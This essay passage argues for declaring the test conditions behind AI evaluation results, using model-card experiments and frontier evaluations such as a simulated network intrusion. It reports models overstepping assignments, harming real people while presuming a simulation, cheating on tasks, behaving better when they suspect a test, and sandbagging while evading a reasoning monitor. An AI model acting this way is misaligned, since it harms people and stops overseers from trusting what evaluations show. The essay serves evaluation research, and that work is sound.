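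Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment on 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote a detailed card for each model. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took around 40 minutes each to write. The team compared downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models without new cards as controls.

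The researchers added the cards in two batches, a week apart. For the 16 models in the second batch, average weekly downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the controls showed no significant change. For the 26 models in the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2%, almost exactly as much as for the controls. The researchers note that US Thanksgiving fell during the first batch's follow-up period and may have hidden an effect. With so few models, chance could also explain much of the difference between the batches.

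Even a clear rise in downloads would not show that people's trust was better placed. Suppose 1,000 people download a model each week, and it suits 600 of them. A card that makes the model look more professional might raise both groups by 29%, to 774 suitable users and 516 unsuitable ones. The share of suitable users would still be 60%, and 116 more people would have the wrong model. A card with clear limits might instead attract 100 more suitable users and put off 300 unsuitable ones. Downloads would fall by 20%, to 800, but the model would suit 87.5% of the people downloading it.

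The new cards also covered much more than limits, so their instructions for running the model could have caused the whole increase in downloads. Download counts don't distinguish someone who tries a model for an afternoon and deletes it from someone who builds a product on it that thousands of people use.

The result is still mildly encouraging for developers. Forty minutes of work on documentation didn't seem to drive users away, and may have attracted some. If that is generally true, fear of losing users is a weak reason to leave a card blank. A card that reported poor results might have a different effect, which this experiment was not designed to isolate.

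### Professionals, language models and organisations

Nearly all the participants in these studies were online workers or volunteers doing an unfamiliar task for a short time. Professionals might do better, because they know their field and may spot a poor answer on their own. They might also be less willing to change their habits. Erlei and colleagues summarise two studies of doctors. In one, endoscopists rationally combined an AI system's advice with their own judgement. In the other, radiologists made better decisions with AI help when the AI's prediction was certain, but failed to adjust properly when it was uncertain. Neither result shows what doctors do when they learn that a model was never tested on patients like theirs.

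None of the experiments involved a chatbot or a coding agent either, so they are weak evidence of how people would use an envelope for a general-purpose model. The calibration gap would also be harder to measure for such a model. In the speed-dating study, participants gave their own answer first, so the researchers could see when an answer changed. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a tenancy agreement often has no answer of their own to change, and may accept part of the reply, check another part and ignore the rest.

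The biggest gap in the evidence is how organisations respond to a declared envelope. None of these studies gave one to a hospital committee or a company's purchasing team and recorded what the group then bought, tested or switched off. Some of the downloads that Liang and colleagues counted may have come from companies, but the figures don't show which downloads those were or what the companies did next.

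Results for individuals may not carry over to organisations. A committee can take weeks over a decision that an online worker makes in seconds, and it can ask the developer questions. Most importantly, it can turn a limit into a rule, as a hospital's drug committee does when it has the ordering software block a medicine for certain patients. But an organisation may sign the contract before anybody reads the limits, or may have no alternative product.

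Lai and colleagues' experiment roughly imitates such rule-making. They asked 240 online workers to act as moderators of a discussion site who had a model for detecting toxic comments. The workers searched for keywords, looked at how the model handled comments containing them, and wrote rules for when to trust it. With these rules, a larger share of the comments the model flagged were truly toxic than when it worked alone. This held even for a model trained on a different kind of data, so people with no special training could set useful limits on a model before using it. But even with the rules, that second model did worse than keyword rules with no model at all.

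The same researchers also mention a real deployment, in which a version of their model reported comments on a Reddit forum. The forum's volunteer moderators asked them to shut it down because it raised too many false alarms. The moderators learned about the model's limits from its mistakes on their forum rather than from a document.

That is one anecdote, and comparable evidence about documents would have to come from organisations that received them. American hospitals have had source attributes for their certified predictive tools since January 2025, but the final HTI-5 rule, released in October 2026, removes the requirement to provide them. In the dispute over the rule, neither ONC nor California named a hospital that had rejected or changed a tool because of its source attributes.

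## What an envelope would contain for frontier model evaluations

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, publish dozens of test scores with each release. Customers use some of these scores to judge how well a model works, and regulators use others to judge how much harm it could do. A test condition that makes a score useful to customers can make it misleading to regulators, and vice versa.

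### Reliability and dangerous capability

Deployers use reliability claims to judge how well a model will do a job under their own conditions, while regulators use dangerous-capability claims to judge the most a model could do, such as helping someone attack computer networks or make a biological weapon.

Write S(e) for a model's success rate with elicitation e, meaning the prompts, tools, software and computing budget that testers use to draw out its best performance. A deployer wants to know S for the setup it will actually use. A regulator wants to know M, the highest value of S(e) that any likely misuser could reach. A test uses one particular elicitation, e₀, and

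S(e₀) ≤ M.

A high score shows that the model is at least that capable, barring luck or leaked test questions, but a low score may only show that the testers didn't try hard enough. Weak prompts also lower reliability scores, but low reliability scores reduce the developer's sales, so it has a strong incentive to improve the prompts. By contrast, a weak test of dangerous capability gives false reassurance and makes the model easier to release. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, OpenAI acknowledges that its capability results are a lower bound and that better prompting, further training or longer runs might reveal more.

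The way an evaluation counts refusals can change the score substantially. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge. Astra scored 63%, well below the expert level of 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning threshold. But it had refused some questions, or answered them only in part, because of its safety training. When OpenAI counted those responses as correct, the score rose to 90%.

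These percentages correspond to 38 and 54 right answers, and the difference is the 16 questions Astra refused. A laboratory that wants help with legitimate work should use the 63%, because a refusal is no more useful to it than a wrong answer. A regulator should pay more attention to the 90%, because somebody may find a way past the refusals. Astra got 38 of the other 44 questions right, and would have reached the threshold by getting only ten of the 16 right.

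The number of attempts can matter even more. Suppose a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time. It will nearly always fail a deployer who runs it once and cannot check the result. But a misuser who makes 50 independent attempts and can tell when one has worked has a 92% chance of at least one success.

### The fields and why each is needed

| Field | For a reliability claim | For a dangerous-capability claim |
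|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version that customers will get | The most capable version, released or not |
| Elicitation | Prompts and software that an ordinary deployer would use | The best that skilled testers could find, and how long they looked |
| Tools | Those in the product | Those a misuser could add |
| Budget | What a deployer would spend on one task | Enough that spending more would add little |
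| Attempts | Usually one | As many as a misuser could afford |
| Safeguards | On | Off, with a separate test of the safeguards |
| Grader | Who or what marked the answers, and how often it errs | The same, with refusals counted separately |
| Exposure to test items | Whether the model could have seen the answers in training | The same |
| Difference from real tasks | How the test compares with customers' work | Which real obstacles the test leaves out or adds |
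| Awareness of being tested | Whether the model works as carefully when it suspects nobody is checking | Whether it might hide an ability or behave better than usual |

The version needs its own field because a model's name can cover several checkpoints, or saved states. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that one checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed a simulated network test in three of ten attempts, and a newer one in six of ten. Ten attempts each are too few to rule out chance as the reason for the difference. But the newer checkpoint also passed a second simulation that no earlier model had passed, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

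A small change in the instructions can move a result much further. In simulated security tasks described in the OpenAI card, outside testers found that Astra acted against systems outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed. When the testers ruled it out more explicitly, that fell to 2 of 500. A deployer who writes vague instructions should expect a rate closer to the first.

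Several envelope fields can affect the gap between two scores. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release, contrasts Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, a security benchmark, with its 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt from software flaws of the previous three months. The obvious explanation is that Astra had seen the older flaws in training, though the newer flaws may also be harder. Anaconda, a software company, notes that the 39% came with a budget of about 75,000 output tokens and from a restricted tier that most customers cannot use. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, needed nearly twice that budget to pass 11%. A buyer who saw only the two percentages could not tell how much of the gap came from exposure in training.

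The way a test is graded can change a score even when the answers stay the same. OpenAI lowers scores on HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical advice, by 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000, because longer answers have more chances to earn marks. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its score fell from 68.2 to 64.7. A clinic that doesn't mind long answers might prefer the unadjusted score. On 22 September, 19 days after publishing the card, OpenAI also revised Astra's results on this group of tests because it had misconfigured the tests.

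OpenAI's card has some good examples of plain disclosure about how tests differ from real tasks. The company replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and checked Astra's behaviour for serious overreach, such as deleting stored data without permission. It found 34 cases, or 0.063%, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI adds that its employees' work differs from that of outside customers, so the results mainly concern risk inside the company. It built other tests from conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that error rates on these will be higher than in ordinary use, though it doesn't say how much higher.

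### A simulated company network

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published an example that uses most of these fields. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* describes tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the models had to break into without human help. It was the hardest such test AISI had built. Unlike in an earlier test, AISI did not plant a weak route for the models to find.

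*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) gives the number of runs, and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the median times and costs.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

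Wilson's method gives a 95% confidence interval of 76% to 100% for 12 successes out of 12. Like the benchmark accuracy, this interval applies only to this network.

The test conditions push the result in different directions when somebody uses it to judge the danger to a real company.

| Condition | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards off | Overstates what the public version would do |
| No security team watching or responding | Overstates success on a defended network |
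| Extra starting access, from a setup error | Overstates the ability to get in from outside |
| No internet access | Probably understates what the models could do |
| Small network, no cloud systems or real users | Could go either way |
| Limited time and choice of prompts | May understate what a failing model could do |

Testing with the safeguards off was right for a dangerous-capability claim, since AISI wanted to know what the models could do, not what they would agree to do. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the summary of its technical report, states that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. The public version still carries some risk. In a separate account of its preparations for releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for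 GPT-5.6 Sol. A determined misuser would keep trying after a refusal, although OpenAI also monitors accounts. The AISI result is closer to what approved security users would get, because OpenAI offers them a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals.

The absence of defenders limits the inference more. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but nobody was there to notice an intruder and respond. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted more than 15 hours, which might give a good security team plenty of time to react but might be too short for a company that checks its alerts once a week. The test did not measure either case, because the models never had to avoid being caught.

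According to Thesis9, a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no login credentials, so they started much like an attacker who already had a foothold. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether the models could break in from outside, but it remains good evidence that they could work their way through a network once inside. If AISI had published only "12 of 12", nobody else could have made this distinction. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in its next version.

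The same conditions have the opposite implications for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed. Having no defenders to avoid made the test easier, so Sol's failure is more reassuring. But Sol also had a limited budget, and AISI accepts that more time, more tokens or different prompts might have changed the result. A regulator should not conclude from this test that Sol is incapable of such an attack. In general, harder conditions make a success stronger evidence of capability and a failure weaker evidence of its absence, so an envelope for a dangerous-capability claim should name each condition and state whether it made the task harder or easier.

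AISI thinks the Astra results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk. OpenAI defines that level partly as the ability to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy fits this definition only if an unmonitored network can count as well protected. AISI had outside experts review the network's design, so the rating seems reasonable. But a regulator whose threshold was serious damage to a live company would need a test with defenders.

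The headlines left out some of the conditions. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin put the five hours in the headline and gave the median, which was nearly three times as long, further down. Some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the network, although building a test is a different task from passing it.

A company that wanted the model to look for weaknesses in its own systems would need quite different evidence of reliability from the "12 of 12" figure. It would want results on many networks like its own, with the safeguards its account would have. It would also want a count of the weaknesses the model missed, because a defender wants to find every way in, not just the one that an attacker needs.

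### Being tested is a condition

If a model can recognise a test and acts differently because of it, testers cannot rely on their usual assumption that it behaves the same in a test as in use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation.

Let a be the share of cases in which a model suspects a test, r₁ its rate of bad behaviour in those cases and r₀ its rate in the rest. The rate that testers observe is

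a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀.

Suppose r₁ is 1% and r₀ is 20%. With a at 96%, testers would see bad behaviour about 1.8% of the time. If the model suspected a test in only 1% of its real work, deployers would see bad behaviour almost 20% of the time, about eleven times the reported rate.

The example assumes that suspicion changes behaviour, but the 96% figure does not establish this. A model can consider that it might be in a test, dismiss the idea and carry on as before. So an envelope needs to record both how often the model suspected a test and how much the suspicion changed its behaviour.

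Some evidence on the second entry comes from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). peralice gave two Anthropic models a task that they could complete by cheating. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but its predecessor Fable 5.1's rate only fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative because it took a couple of days, and chose the wording change that had looked most telling in earlier work. Even so, the difference between the two versions suggests that developers should measure this effect afresh for each release.

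In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) says that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 has the first entry but little of the second. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge model scored each transcript of the company's behavioural audit. In 43% of transcripts, the judge found that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that the card gives little indication of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. The 43% is compatible with AISI's 96%, because AISI counted all cases where the model considered that it might be in a test.

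OpenAI tried to make its tests harder to recognise by replaying its employees' coding tasks with the earlier conversation intact and having Astra write only the last turn. Astra's reasoning still mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. On tasks where neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned a possible test, Astra had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, close to the 53% for the whole set. Voiced suspicion therefore probably doesn't explain why Astra looked better, though unvoiced suspicion still could.

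Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. The model's output indicated awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it was set to reason. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under those conditions were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

When a model suspects it is being tested, its bad behaviour deserves more weight than its good behaviour. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took harmful action against real people during an AISI security test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that the people were part of the simulation. It also frequently went ahead in cases where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be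 harmed. The paper advises evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Later models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether this was due to better training or awareness of being tested.

A model might deliberately do badly on a dangerous-capability evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. On OpenAI's instructions, Astra lowered its score on a test of hazardous knowledge from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately failed. Because Astra was told to do this, the result isn't evidence that it sandbags unprompted, but OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch a model that sandbagged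 covertly. If a model could do so, the envelope for a low score should state why the developer believes the model was trying.

### What system cards report now

The card for GPT-6 Astra already contains much of an envelope, but readers have to assemble it from a very long document. For most of the safety tests, OpenAI notes whether system-level safeguards were on. For the laboratory-knowledge test, it gives the number of questions, the format, the threshold and the reason for thinking the questions had not leaked. Elicitation is the weakest field. The introduction to the capability tests mentions prompting and scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) "where relevant", but does not describe what OpenAI tried.

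OpenAI's next card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), separates the tests the company used to decide whether the model crossed a danger threshold from "additional informational assessments", so readers can see which scores supported the decision. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 adds a field that few other documents have, an estimate of awareness based on the model's internal states instead of its words.

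Outside evaluators can also report results in a more useful form than a single percentage. The security firm Irregular worked with OpenAI on a test of 226 challenges. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* groups the challenges by predicted difficulty, so a regulator can see whether a model solved more of the hard ones or only more of the easy ones.

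Developers elsewhere document much less. In *Responsible AI in the OSS*, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues examined 456,545 usable models on Hugging Face as of June 2024. Developers had documented an evaluation for 15.9% of them and risks for 2.2%. Among 789 models on the site's main leaderboard, higher-scoring models were less likely to have any documentation of risks and limits. The study can't show why, but a leaderboard gives developers no credit for stating where a score stops applying.

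### Reporting standards and laws

STREAM, a standard that Tegan McCaslin, Jide Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025, comes closest to a full envelope for dangerous-capability tests. They wrote it for benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge. A developer that follows it reports the model version, the safeguards, the elicitation, the grading method, the uncertainty in the results and how well human experts did on the same questions.

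Evaluation cards apply the idea of a model card to a test. One version, the audit card that Leon Staufer and colleagues proposed in 2025, also covers who the evaluators were, what access they had and who reviewed their work. Those details would matter for Apollo's test of Astra, since Apollo could see the model's reasoning on only two of the test's three days. NIST's draft guide to automated benchmark tests, from January 2026, advises evaluators to define what they want to measure, record their settings and qualify their claims to match, but following the guide is voluntary, as is using the cards.

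The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act's duties for such models. These duties are separate from the Act's accuracy rules for high-risk systems. Under the code, developers of the most capable models should match the elicitation that likely misusers could achieve and reduce the risk of a model hiding its abilities. They send the resulting report to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

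California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't specify any of the fields in the table below, so a developer could comply without disclosing its budget or its number of attempts. But the law also bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a developer that presented a weak test as proof of safety might break that rule.

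| Field | GPT-6 Astra card | STREAM | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Reported | Required | Required |
| Elicitation, tools and budget | Partly reported | Required | Must match likely misusers |
| Attempts and uncertainty | Reported for some tests | Required | Part of expected rigour |
| Safeguards | Reported for most safety tests | Required | Evaluators need a version with few safeguards |
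| Grader | Reported for some tests | Required | Sample outputs go to the AI Office |
| Exposure to test items | Reported for some tests | No heading of its own | Part of expected rigour |
| Difference from real tasks | Often reported | Link to a real threat required | Must reflect expected use |
| Awareness of being tested | Reported for several tests | No heading of its own | Developers must reduce the risk of sandbagging |

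None of these documents clearly separates the two kinds of claim. STREAM and the EU code deal with danger, so a hospital or law firm choosing a model would find little in them about how well the model will do ordinary work. A deployer's best source is still the system card, which lists scores for both purposes together, though safeguards may have been on for some tests and off for others.

### Secrecy, cost and turnover

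Developers object that publishing test conditions could help misusers or spoil a test for future models. This justifies withholding the questions and the model's answers, but not most of the envelope's fields. OpenAI described its 60 laboratory questions without printing them, and AISI could report the number of runs, the safeguards and the setup error without helping anyone misuse a model. Elicitation is the hard case, because a detailed account of what worked best could be a guide to misuse. A developer could give regulators that account and tell the public how many people worked on elicitation, for how long and with what budget. SB 53 already allows redactions for trade secrets and public safety if the developer describes what it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keeps the full text for five years.

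Complaints about the cost of testing are fair. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that computing costs are soaring and that some testers get far less time with new models before release. Declaring the test conditions adds little to the cost, because testers already have them on file. Extra runs may not be the main expense either. At the median cost, 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy come to about $2,000, which is little compared with the cost of five months of work by the people who built the network. The envelope matters more when testers are short of time, because a clean result after three days should count for less than one after three months.

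The most serious objection is turnover, because an envelope tied to one version can be out of date before an outside group has finished checking it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and published the card for GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later. AISI took twice that long to build Zero Energy.

But the two kinds of claim stay valid for different lengths of time. AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra could get through Zero Energy will stay true of that version, and regulators can reasonably assume that its successors can do it too until a test shows otherwise. A finding that a model could not do something expires sooner, because a new checkpoint, a better tool or a better prompt may overturn it. Reliability figures also expire, since an update can make a model worse at a particular job. Developers could therefore put an end date on negative findings and reliability figures, and rerun a small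 fixed set of tests on each new version to decide whether the old figures still hold. OpenAI could record this in the GPT-6 Astra card's dated change log, which already has entries on three days from its first month.
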